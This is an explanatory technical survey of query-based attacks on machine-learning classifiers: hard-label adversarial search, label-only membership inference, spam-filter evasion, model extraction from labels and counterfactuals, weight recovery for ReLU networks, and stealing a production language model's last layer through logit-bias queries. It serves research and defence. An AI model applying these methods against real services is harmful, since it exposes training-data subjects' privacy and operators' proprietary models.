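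| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median queries | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success | ImageNet, ResNet-50: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng et al. | 31.0% | 1,531 | 14.2% | 656 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 1,649 | 36.0% | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 714 | 19.9% | 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 344 | 99.8% | 296 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's median of 183 queries on ImageNet is for the easiest fifth of the images. Chen and Gu note that Sign-OPT was designed for L2, which puts it at a disadvantage here.

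RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they looked. A classifier trained with a method called feature scattering labelled 70.4% of test images correctly under a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, but only 44.5% under RayS, which used labels alone and up to 40,000 queries per image. Gradient attacks rely on a loss function that may lead them in the wrong direction, while RayS measures the distance to the boundary directly. Against ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, the gradient attack did slightly better, leaving 50.6% of images correctly labelled compared with 54.0% for RayS.

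### Aiming for one class in 2026

RayS is much weaker when the new label must be a particular class, because most sign directions never reach that class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (*GuidedRay*, 2026) start from a natural sample of the wanted class, such as a photograph of a cat. For each pixel value, they note whether the cat photograph is brighter or darker than the original image, and they use those signs as the direction. They then query one point in that direction, as far from the original as the cat photograph is, to test whether the classifier labels it "cat". If it doesn't, they rotate, crop, recolour or add noise to the photograph and try again. Once a direction works, they use RayS's block flips to shorten the distance.

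Their tests gave the following success rates for reaching a randomly chosen class. Tangent and Bounce are two other recent attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 9.1% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
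| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet tests allowed changes of up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is four times the limit in Chen and Gu's test and large enough to be visible. GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when it used thirty photographs of the wanted class instead of one. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers hardened by adversarial training, it succeeded on only 5.7% of images, though no competing method exceeded 1.3%.

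Yuan and colleagues left out attacks that use the attacker's own model, so their table doesn't show which hard-label attack is strongest overall. Work has also continued on untargeted attacks, where any change of label counts as success. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to speed up the search over directions, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) keeps RayS's objective and restricted set of directions.

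### One neighbourhood at a time

A finished search gives one boundary point, the class on its far side, and an upper limit on the input's distance from the boundary. The distance is only an upper limit because the search may have stopped at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. Suppose the original input is at zero and the label changes at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1.2. A search that starts to the right of 1.2 will shrink the distance to 1.2 and stop there, even though the other boundary is closer, because any small change in direction from the input increases the distance. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on the same photograph ended at two distinct points, at similar distances from it.

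Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable steps, HopSkipJump's updates approach a point where the line to the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. Both points in the example meet that condition, so the proof allows the search to end at either one.

An L2 search that gets this far also gives at least an approximate boundary normal. If the victim's boundary is one flat surface, a boundary point and its normal describe the whole boundary. For a neural network, they describe only one small piece, and the attacker has to search again from another input to learn about another piece.

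Repeating the search gets expensive. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, searching from 10,000 starting inputs would take:

| Method | Queries per input | Total queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, rough | 1,000 | 10 million | 4 days |
| HopSkipJump, closer | 20,000 | 200 million | 77 days |
| Boundary Attack, run to the end | 1.2 million | 12 billion | 12.7 years |

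The search in each row yields 10,000 boundary points, and the extra queries only bring those points closer to their starting inputs. Plain bisection at 20 queries a line would find 500,000 boundary points with the 10 million queries in the first row. Someone who wants to know where the boundary runs, rather than which point is closest to a particular input, has little reason to run the search.

### Distance and the training set

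An input's distance from the boundary is evidence of whether the classifier was trained on it. Training adjusts a classifier until it labels its training examples correctly, which tends to push the boundary away from them, so an input unusually far from the boundary is more likely to be one of them. Guessing whether an input was in the training set is called membership inference, and a correct guess can reveal, for example, that a patient took part in a trial for a particular disease.

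In 2021, Choquette-Choo and colleagues published a label-only version of this test, as did Li and Zhang. Both methods measure how far an input must change before its label flips, and call the input a member if that distance exceeds a threshold. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reports that the two methods set the threshold differently. Choquette-Choo and colleagues train their own model on labelled data, so they know which inputs are its members. Li and Zhang use synthetic inputs, which needs no labelled data but takes more queries.

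Oksuz and colleagues report that Choquette-Choo and colleagues' test was right for 89.2% of inputs on a dataset of visited locations, 87.4% on one of shopping records and 80.3% on one of Texas hospital records. The test used about 10,000 queries per input. They also cite the 2021 work as showing that label-only tests can perform about as well as tests that use confidence scores if queries are unlimited.

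Another membership test uses far fewer queries, only one per input. It classifies an input as a member of the training set if the victim labels it correctly, a rule that Oksuz and colleagues trace to Yeom and colleagues (2018). The test works well on a victim that has memorised its training set. If the victim labels every training example correctly but only 51% of new ones, and half of the tested inputs are members, the test is right about 74% of the time. A distance test has to be more accurate than this to justify its extra queries.

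### Testing membership on a copy

At 10,000 queries per input, testing 100 people takes a million queries. LoMime uses the million queries to train a copy of the victim, then measures distances on the copy without querying the victim again. The copy also accepts inputs that a real service might reject, such as a yes-or-no feature set to 0.3.

Oksuz and colleagues start with real records, about a tenth as many as in the victim's training set. They make synthetic inputs by randomly flipping features in those records, and pick the ones the current copy classifies with the least confidence. They narrow these down to a varied set close to the copy's worst errors, query the victim on that set, add its labels to the training data and retrain the copy.

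The paper sets the threshold without labelled data by measuring how far random inputs are from the copy's decision boundary and taking the largest distance. It prints the final rule backwards, counting inputs below the threshold as members, which would make every one of those random inputs a member.

The last column below is the expected accuracy of the one-query rule, calculated from each victim's accuracy on new inputs and assuming that half of the tested inputs are members:

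| Data | Queries to train the copy | Agreement with victim | Membership accuracy on copy | Membership accuracy on victim | One-query rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| Shopping | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% | 67% |
| | 1 million | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 67% |
| Hospital | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% | 74% |
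| | 1 million | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 74% |

With the larger query budgets, the test works as well on the copy as on the victim for locations and shopping. For the hospital data, the gap is 4.4 points, which contradicts the abstract's claim of accuracy within 1% of the victim's, and the million-query copy beats the one-query rule by less than three points. The million-query shopping copy's accuracy of 85.0% is misattributed in the paper's discussion to the 100,000-query copy, which barely beats the one-query rule.

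Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted their victims, which labelled nearly all of their training examples correctly but only 51% to 65% of new inputs. A victim with a smaller gap between these two accuracies should reveal less, and their tests of defences on the location data suggest that it does. A penalty on large weights raised the victim's accuracy on new inputs from 60.8% to 66.6% and cut membership accuracy on the copy from 88.3% to 82.0%. DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, cut membership accuracy to 72.0% at the noisiest setting and lowered the victim's accuracy on new inputs by less than one point.

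## How many queries recover a simple classifier exactly?

To recover a linear classifier, the questioner needs only one boundary point and the normal there. For the lender's classifier, bisection shows that the label changes at a debt of 20 when income is 50, and at a debt of 86.67 when income is 150. The extra 100 of income offsets 66.67 of debt, so the weights on income and debt are in the ratio 2 : −3. At the first boundary point, 2 × 50 − 3 × 20 = 40, so the constant is −40. Labels determine the weights and constant only up to scale, so the questioner can recover only the ratio 2 : −3 : −40.

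The step in income can be this long because the boundary is flat. If each debt is correct to within 0.01, the ratio is off by at most 0.0002.

With d features, the questioner needs one search for the first boundary point and d − 1 more for the ratios. If each search narrows its line segment to a fraction ε of its original length, the total is about d·log₂(1/ε) queries. For 20 features and 30 halvings per search, that is 600 queries.

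Halving the range of each of 20 unknowns 30 times singles out one of 2⁶⁰⁰ candidate classifiers. Each two-label answer gives at most one bit of information, so no label-only method can do this with many fewer than 600 queries.

Bisection always leaves a small interval of possible values, so recovery is exact only if the attacker knows something about how the victim stores its weights. If all the weights are whole numbers no larger than 1,000, for example, two different ratios of them differ by at least one millionth. Measuring a ratio to within less than half a millionth therefore identifies it exactly. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) makes the same point for any linear classifier whose weights have a known number of digits.

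Someone who can't choose the inputs needs far more labels. According to Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, learning a linear classifier from random labelled examples takes on the order of d/ε of them, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 20 features, and leaving out all constants, the two formulas give:

| Error ε | Random examples, d/ε | Chosen queries, d·log₂(1/ε) |
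|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 133 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 266 |
| 1 in a million | 20 million | 399 |

In the column for random examples, ε is the share of inputs that the learner mislabels, but in the column for chosen queries it is the precision of the parameters. The two measures are closely related if the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, because the mislabelled share is then the angle between the true and estimated normals divided by 180 degrees.

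### The cheapest way past a spam filter

Lowd and Meek studied how easily a spammer could get a message through a filter, and treated the filter's weights only as a means to that end. Their spammer has one blocked message, one accepted message and a penalty for changing each feature. The spammer wants an accepted message that can be made from their preferred one with the lowest total penalty.

For features that can take any value, their algorithm first changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so the algorithm measures the other features' weights relative to it. It does this from the boundary, using the detours described earlier with a step of one unit. If even a very large change to a feature doesn't flip the label, the algorithm treats that feature's weight as zero.

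The lowest-cost change then uses a single feature, the one with the largest weight per unit of cost. A refused loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $25,000 could reach the boundary by earning $7,500 more or owing $5,000 less. If both changes cost the same per $1,000, reducing the debt costs less than raising the income or any mixture of the two. Lowd and Meek prove that their algorithm finds a change within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the written length of the weights.

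Many spam filters only register whether a word is present, which rules out bisection. Lowd and Meek show that it can be very hard to tell whether a word affects the label at all. Suppose the other words have whole-number weights, the threshold is a whole number t, and the one remaining word has a weight of 0.5. That word changes the label only in a message whose other weights add up to exactly t. Deciding whether such a message exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

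A spammer can evade a filter without recovering it exactly. If adding or removing any word counts as one change, the spammer can start from a message the filter accepts and undo its differences from the preferred spam one by one, keeping each reversal if the message is still accepted. The spammer also tries replacing any two remaining changes with one new change. When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter.

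Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two kinds of linear filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list:

| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6.5 million |
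| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

Restricting the spammer to 1,000 common words cut the median number of queries by about 90% and added only a few words to the message. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a first word that mattered, which were 16% of runs on the naive Bayes filter and 28% on the other filter.

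*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to nonlinear classifiers in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The number of queries stays polynomial in the number of features, and the attacker never reconstructs the boundary.

### Boundaries with several flat pieces

The earliest query algorithms for neural networks dealt with threshold neurons, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of these neurons, each neuron's output switches across a plane. The label can change only where a hidden neuron switches, so every piece of the decision boundary lies on some neuron's plane. In a ReLU network, each flat piece of the boundary depends on many neurons, so an attacker has to study the bends between the pieces.

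Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes how Baum's algorithm finds the planes. The algorithm bisects between two examples with different labels to reach a boundary point, then nudges that point in various directions, returning to the boundary each time. After collecting as many boundary points as the network has inputs and checking that they all lie on one plane, it can solve for the neuron's weights and threshold, up to a common multiplier. It repeats this with other pairs of examples until it has enough planes, then uses labelled examples to work out how the network combines them.

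*Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991) proves that, for networks with up to four hidden neurons, the method reaches any chosen accuracy in polynomial time with high probability. Baum and Lang note that the corresponding problem without queries is NP-hard even with two hidden neurons.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger networks because several planes can pass between the same two examples. Each bisection finds only one of them, and in some arrangements repeated bisections keep finding the same planes and miss the others.

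Baum and Lang tested five random networks, each with 200 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. In each network, searches between 10,000 pairs of examples found at least 197 of the 200 planes, and the resulting copy labelled at least 98% of new inputs correctly. Locating 200 planes takes about 800,000 queries, at 200 points per plane and 20 halvings per point. Searches that land on a known plane add to that total.

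Their test on parity, where the label is whether a list of 200 bits contains an odd number of ones, shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a copy has recovered the victim's weights. The victim had 200 parallel planes, one between each number of ones and the next. The search found only the 46 in the middle, so the copy had less than a quarter of the victim's hidden neurons. It still labelled 99.7% of random inputs correctly, because almost all random 200-bit lists contain between 77 and 123 ones. But it would give a list with 10 ones the same label as a list with 11, because it had no plane to separate them.

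If the boundary is curved, the same search produces tangents to it. For two interlocking spirals, Baum and Lang built networks that averaged 54 hidden neurons and 29 mistakes on 576 test points.

A classifier can also have several flat pieces because it applies several conditions at once. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who have a positive score, an income above 20 and a debt below 60. The approved region is the intersection of three half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a plane. This region is convex, so a line that starts inside it crosses the boundary at most once, and bisection can't skip a crossing. Each search finds one face, and the usual detours measure its direction. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (Baum, 1990) gives a query algorithm for intersections of any number of half-spaces.

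Kwek and Pitt (1998) proved in *PAC Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Membership Queries* that a learner can combine random labelled examples with chosen queries to learn an intersection of half-spaces in time polynomial in the number of features, the number of half-spaces and 1/ε. The examples supply a point inside the region, which the learner needs to start the bisection. However, ε is the share of inputs from the examples' distribution that the learner may still mislabel, so it can miss a face that excludes only a few unusual applicants and still meet the guarantee.

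### What label-only retraining achieved

Tramèr and colleagues compared Lowd and Meek's line searches with three ways of training a copy on the victim's labels. Uniform retraining queries random points. Line-search retraining bisects to find points near the victim's boundary and trains on every query. Adaptive retraining trains a copy on random points, then for several rounds queries new points near the copy's boundary and retrains.

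On two-class logistic regressions with 2 to 112 features, Lowd and Meek's attack needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well, or 50 per parameter. Adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries. It did better with few queries because the line searches in Lowd and Meek's attack measure one feature at a time and leave the rest unknown if the queries run out. With enough queries to search every feature, Lowd and Meek's attack was clearly the most efficient.

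The table gives the average number of queries for the types of victim they tested. The last column shows how many their attacks needed when the victim returned probabilities.

| Victim | Label-only queries | Agreement on test inputs | Queries with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 827 | over 99% | 41 |
| Logistic regression, three or more classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 |
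| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 108,200 | 99.2% | 5,410 |
| Support-vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | over 99% | not applicable |

Adaptive retraining worked best of the three retraining strategies on the multiclass regressions and support-vector machines. On the neural networks, neither adaptive retraining nor line searches did much better than random points. Line searches also did no better than random points on the multiclass regressions, perhaps because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries.

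The copies of the multiclass regressions agreed with the victim models less often on random points than on test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the test inputs lying far from the boundary. The neural-network copies agreed with their victim models on 98.2% of random points.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions the low query counts in this literature, noting that researchers in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, report less impressive results. It attributes most of the apparent success of extraction to the attackers' access to data. One of its examples is Tramèr and colleagues' extraction of a neural network with around a thousand queries. Data access doesn't explain that result, because their attacker had no training data. The victim returned a probability for each of five classes, so each query gave five equations. The figure comparable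 with active learning is the label-only one, 108,200 queries.

### Extraction as active learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalise the connection between active learning and model extraction. In query-synthesis active learning, the learner can construct any input and ask for its label, as an extraction attacker does. Any such learner that reaches a given error with q queries is therefore also an extraction attack that reaches the same error with q queries.

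One algorithm for linear classifiers keeps track of which classifiers fit all the labels so far and constructs each query to rule out as many of them as possible. For a victim with 64 features, it took 900 queries to estimate the boundary's unit normal vector to within 0.0001. This is close to the limit for one-bit answers, d·log₂(1/ε), which is about 850 queries for d = 64 features and an error of ε = 0.0001. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the attack would have cost 9 cents.

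Noisy labels raised the cost but didn't prevent the extraction. When the victim flipped each label with 40% probability, a different algorithm reached the same precision with 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. Its designers assumed that the attacker knows the flipping probability.

Both algorithms are for linear boundaries. For support-vector machines with curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed adaptive retraining so that the attacker generates a batch of random points, queries only the one closest to the current copy's boundary, and retrains after each query. They report that this was between 5 and 224 times as efficient as Tramèr and colleagues' version, which used several queries on each line search.

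### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income exceeds 40, and gives a label at the end of each path, called a leaf. Tramèr and colleagues extracted trees hosted by BigML using both the label and the confidence value in each answer. The confidence value often identified the leaf that the input had reached. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new leaf, they recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,722 queries. When the service also accepted inputs with missing features, they needed 1,150.

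Someone who sees only labels can't detect a split between two leaves with the same label. For example, if a tree splits at an income of 40 but approves applicants on both sides, no query will find that threshold. Removing the split changes no label, so a copy of the tree without it is still functionally equivalent.

A rare leaf can be as hard to find as the narrow regions described earlier. If a tree outputs "refuse" for only one combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about different features, finding that combination with random inputs would take about a million queries on average. A copy that always outputs "approve" would be wrong on only about one input in a million.

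The known guarantees allow errors of this kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues apply Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm to decision trees with yes-or-no features. It finds a function that disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε. The method extends to features with a fixed number of possible values, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the more general trees that commercial services use.

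Tramèr and colleagues didn't test label-only extraction of trees. They expected retraining to work poorly because tree-learning algorithms choose one question at a time and never revise earlier ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later tried a different method. Before querying an input, it estimates how much worse the best tree would fit the labels so far if it had to give that input the opposite label, and uses the estimate to decide whether to query. They report that this method extracted trees about as efficiently as the earlier attacks, without using leaf identifiers.

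### When the service explains a refusal

Some services return more than a label because customers want to know what they could change. A counterfactual explanation gives a refused applicant an input that the classifier would have approved. If this input is the closest approved one by straight-line distance, it gives both a boundary point and the normal there, so it replaces all d searches.

For the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25, the closest approved point has an income of about 52.31 and a debt of about 21.54. The changes, 2.31 and −3.46, are in the ratio 2 : −3, and the new point lies on the boundary. Therefore, for a linear classifier with any number of features, one refused query gives the complete boundary.

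On a curved boundary, each closest counterfactual gives one tangent plane. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) show in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that if the approved region is convex and its boundary smooth, a copy built from n random tangents is expected to disagree with the original on a fraction of order n^(−2/(d−1)) of uniformly random inputs, where d is the number of features. Halving the disagreement takes twice as many tangents with three features and about 720 times as many with 20.

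Practical explanation methods often return a point near the boundary that isn't the closest one to the applicant, so the direction from the applicant to that point may not be normal to the boundary. An earlier attack added these points to the copy's training data as approved examples. Training then tends to place the copy's boundary between these points and the refused applicants, which moves it into the refused region.

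Dissanayake and Dutta's "clamping" attack corrects this shift. During training, it penalises the copy if it gives a counterfactual an approval probability below 0.5, but not if the probability is higher. This draws the copy's boundary towards the counterfactuals without forcing it through any that lie well inside the approved region. They compared the two attacks on four public datasets with 400 queries each, using copies with a similar architecture to the victim's:

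| Data | Test inputs: earlier attack | Test inputs: clamping | Random inputs: earlier attack | Random inputs: clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Reoffending | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit-card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home-equity credit | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Both attacks received the same explanations, so the gains come from using them better. The comparison doesn't measure how much worse an attacker would do with 400 plain labels. Each refused query in these tests also gave the attacker a second labelled point, so 400 queries could provide up to 800 training examples.

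### When the customer can adjust the scores

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score for how well it continues the text. An interface that returns only the highest-scoring token returns a hard label. Some interfaces also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens' scores, for example to discourage an unwanted word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use these biases to measure the scores.

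Suppose the token "yes" has the top score, 7.0, and "no" has 4.6. Adding a bias to "no" changes the output once the bias exceeds 2.4, the difference between the two scores. The attacker can find this difference by binary search on the bias, keeping the text fixed. Narrowing the range from 0–100 to a width of 0.001 takes 17 queries. Repeating the search for other tokens gives their scores relative to the top one.

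The bias also shows the scale of the scores, which labels alone do not. Dividing every score by ten would leave the unbiased labels unchanged but reduce the tipping bias from 2.4 to 0.24.

With scores from enough different texts, the attacker can also learn about the model's last layer, which calculates the scores for all tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the length of that list and, up to an unknown linear transformation, the layer's weights. They reported that OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack can still work when the probabilities are hidden if customers can bias individual tokens and see which one scores highest.

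## How can bends in the boundary reveal a neural network's weights?

A neuron in a ReLU network is on when its weighted inputs and bias add up to more than zero, and off otherwise. While no neuron switches, the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the boundary between two classes is flat. When a neuron switches, the network computes a different weighted sum, and the boundary bends.

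Take a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ + 10)

Its score is s = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 10, and it returns label 1 if s is positive and label 0 otherwise. While h₃ is on, the boundary has four flat pieces:

| Neurons on | Boundary | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | x₃ = 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| h₁, h₃ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| h₂, h₃ | x₂ + x₃ = 2 | (0, 1, 1) |
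| h₁, h₂, h₃ | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 2 | (1, 2, 1) |

Switching on h₁ adds h₁'s weights, (1, 1, 0), to the normal, whether h₂ is on or off. In any ReLU network, when a neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off, the normal changes by a multiple of that neuron's weights. The multiple depends on the later layers.

Along the line with x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 5, the score stays at 5 until x₁ reaches zero and then starts to rise. An attacker who sees scores can therefore find a point on h₁'s switching plane at x₁ = 0. An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from this line, because the label is 1 everywhere along it. That attacker has to look for dual points, where h₁'s switching plane meets the decision boundary.

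### Guessing which neurons are on

The first label-only attack to aim at functional equivalence for ReLU networks, by Yi Chen and colleagues, measures the boundary's flat pieces instead of looking for bends. It tries to work out which neurons are on in each one. If only one neuron in the first hidden layer is on, the boundary normal is a multiple of that neuron's weights.

For each neuron, the example network's boundary has a piece where only that neuron is on. With only h₁ on, the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 10 and its normal is (1, 1, 0). With only h₂ on, the normal is (0, 1, 0), and with only h₃ on, it is (0, 0, 1). The piece where all three are on has the normal (1, 2, 1), which is the sum of the other three, so the output layer gives the neurons equal weight. Four pieces are enough to find the weights of three neurons, and in general n neurons need n + 1.

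However, labels don't show which neurons are on at a boundary point. The attack therefore picks n + 1 of the pieces it has measured, assumes they are the right ones, and solves for a network. It rejects candidates that don't fit the other measured pieces and keeps the remaining candidate that best reproduces the victim's labels.

A network with n neurons in k hidden layers can have nearly 2ⁿ combinations of neurons that are on. Yi Chen and colleagues estimate that the computation takes about n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps. With one hidden layer, that is about 8 million steps for four neurons and 3 × 10³⁴ for ten. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack's query count as polynomial, but the formula in the 2024 paper also contains a factor of 2ⁿ, which doubles with each added neuron.

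The attack was practical only for networks with at most four hidden neurons. One test network with random weights had 100,489 parameters, but nearly all of them were weights on its 25,120 inputs. Extracting it took 107 million queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all of one million random inputs. Yi Chen and colleagues also extracted small two-label classifiers trained on handwritten digits and photographs.

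In tests on a network with 2,048 inputs and four neurons, bisecting to 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹² took 14% more queries and cut the largest parameter error from 0.0007 to 0.000005.

### Walking to a bend

Carlini and colleagues avoid most of this guessing by looking for bends, because a bend normally comes from a single neuron. Their search works as follows:

1. Bisect between two random inputs with different labels to find a boundary point, p.
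2. Take a random step away from p. Then bisect back to the boundary, heading for whichever of the two starting inputs has the other label. This gives a second boundary point, q.
3. If p and q lie on the same flat piece, the line through them runs along the boundary. Follow it until the boundary turns away.
4. Bisect once more to find a boundary point on the new piece.

In the example, suppose that p is (−1, 0, 0) and that the line runs along the first axis. The attacker can check whether the line is still on the boundary by querying one point slightly above it and one slightly below:

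| x₁ | Label at x₃ = 0.001 | Label at x₃ = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

At x₁ = 0.1 both points have label 1, so the boundary no longer passes between them. Bisecting between −0.1 and 0.1 places the bend at x₁ = 0, to within about 0.001.

The attacker then measures the normal on each side, using the axis-by-axis detours described earlier, and gets (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The two pieces lie in the planes x₃ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0, which meet in a line through the origin with direction (1, −1, 0). The points on this line near the bend are all dual points of h₁, so the line must lie in h₁'s switching plane. The attacker has found this part of the switching plane without detecting h₁ switch anywhere off the boundary.

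With d inputs, each piece of the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and two neighbouring pieces meet in a space of d − 2 dimensions, called the dual space. Measuring the two pieces' normals takes most of the queries. At the earlier estimate of 123,000 queries per normal for 3,072 inputs, finding one dual point and its dual space takes about 246,000 queries.

### Why one dual point is not enough

In the example, subtracting one normal from the other gives h₁'s weights: (1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 0). An attacker who sees scores could do this, because the slope of the score gives both the length and direction of each normal. An attacker who sees only labels learns only the direction, so they could equally record the first normal as (2, 2, 2), and the subtraction would give (2, 2, 1), which is wrong.

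Geometrically, the same gap exists because the attacker knows only one line in h₁'s switching plane, and many different planes contain that line.

A second dual point of the same neuron usually settles the matter, provided that the boundary has a different tilt there. Where x₂ is above 2, h₂ is on and tilts the boundary. A walk from (−4, 3, −1) along the first axis reaches a bend at (−3, 3, −1), between pieces with normals (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). These pieces meet in a line with direction (1, −1, 1). Both dual lines lie in h₁'s plane, so h₁'s weights must be perpendicular to both. The cross product gives that direction:

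(1, −1, 0) × (1, −1, 1) = (−1, −1, 0).

The weights are therefore (1, 1, 0) up to an unknown multiplier, which may be negative. This vector is called the neuron's signature. The attacker must then determine on which side of the plane the neuron is active, a separate step called sign recovery. Any dual point gives the bias, because the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero there. At (−3, 3, −1), the weighted sum is −3 + 3 = 0, so the bias is zero.

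Biswas and colleagues prove that two different dual spaces of a first-layer neuron are enough when the network has at least three inputs. The proof assumes that only this neuron switches at each dual point, that the same two classes compete on both sides of the bend, and that the neuron's plane crosses the boundary at an angle. With two inputs, each dual space is a single point and has no direction, so the attacker has to use the positions of the dual points instead.

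Two nearly parallel dual lines determine the weights little better than one does. Biswas and colleagues also bound the error in the recovered weights. If each line's direction, written as a vector of length 1, is off by up to 0.001, the bound is about 0.4 degrees for the two lines in the example, which are 35 degrees apart, and about 13 degrees for two lines 1 degree apart.

### Grouping the dual points by neuron

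Each search ends at a bend caused by an unknown neuron, so the attacker must work out which dual points come from the same neuron before combining them. In three dimensions, two dual lines of the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, while two unrelated lines rarely do. For example, h₃ has a dual line through (4, 4, −10) with direction (2, −1, 0), and the first dual line of h₁ passes through (0, 0, 0) with direction (1, −1, 0). Both lines are horizontal, but they are not parallel and one is 10 units above the other. No plane contains both, so they belong to different neurons.

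With more inputs, the attacker can usually tell from the directions alone whether two dual spaces belong to the same neuron. If there are ten inputs, each dual space has eight dimensions. Two dual spaces of the same neuron together span only nine dimensions, because every direction in them is perpendicular to the neuron's weights, while two from different neurons usually span all ten.

Carlini and colleagues test this by stacking directions from both dual spaces in a matrix and finding its rank, the number of independent directions. If the matrix is missing a dimension, its smallest singular value is exactly zero. Small measurement errors would make almost any such matrix look full rank, so they check whether this value is close to zero. The test wrongly matched about one pair in a million, and a second test on groups of three removed all the false matches.

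Two dual points on the same flat piece can pass the rank test even when different neurons cause their bends. In the example, the piece x₃ = 0 borders a bend caused by h₁, with direction (1, −1, 0), and another caused by h₂, with direction (1, 0, 0). Both lines lie in the plane x₃ = 0, so the test wrongly matches them. Their cross product is (0, 0, 1), which is the normal of that piece of the boundary, not the weights of h₁ or h₂. The attacker can avoid this false match by rejecting pairs that share a boundary normal.

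Biswas and colleagues note that the boundary also bends where a third class takes over from one of the two competing classes. No neuron causes these bends, so the search can return false dual points there.

### Peeling off the recovered layers

A neuron in the second hidden layer is harder to recognise because its switching surface bends too. Suppose the example had a second-layer neuron that computes max(0, h₁ + 3h₂ − 5). Its switching surface has the normal (1, 1, 0) where h₁ is on and h₂ is off, and (1, 4, 0) where both are on, so the neuron's dual points from the two regions don't match in the rank test.

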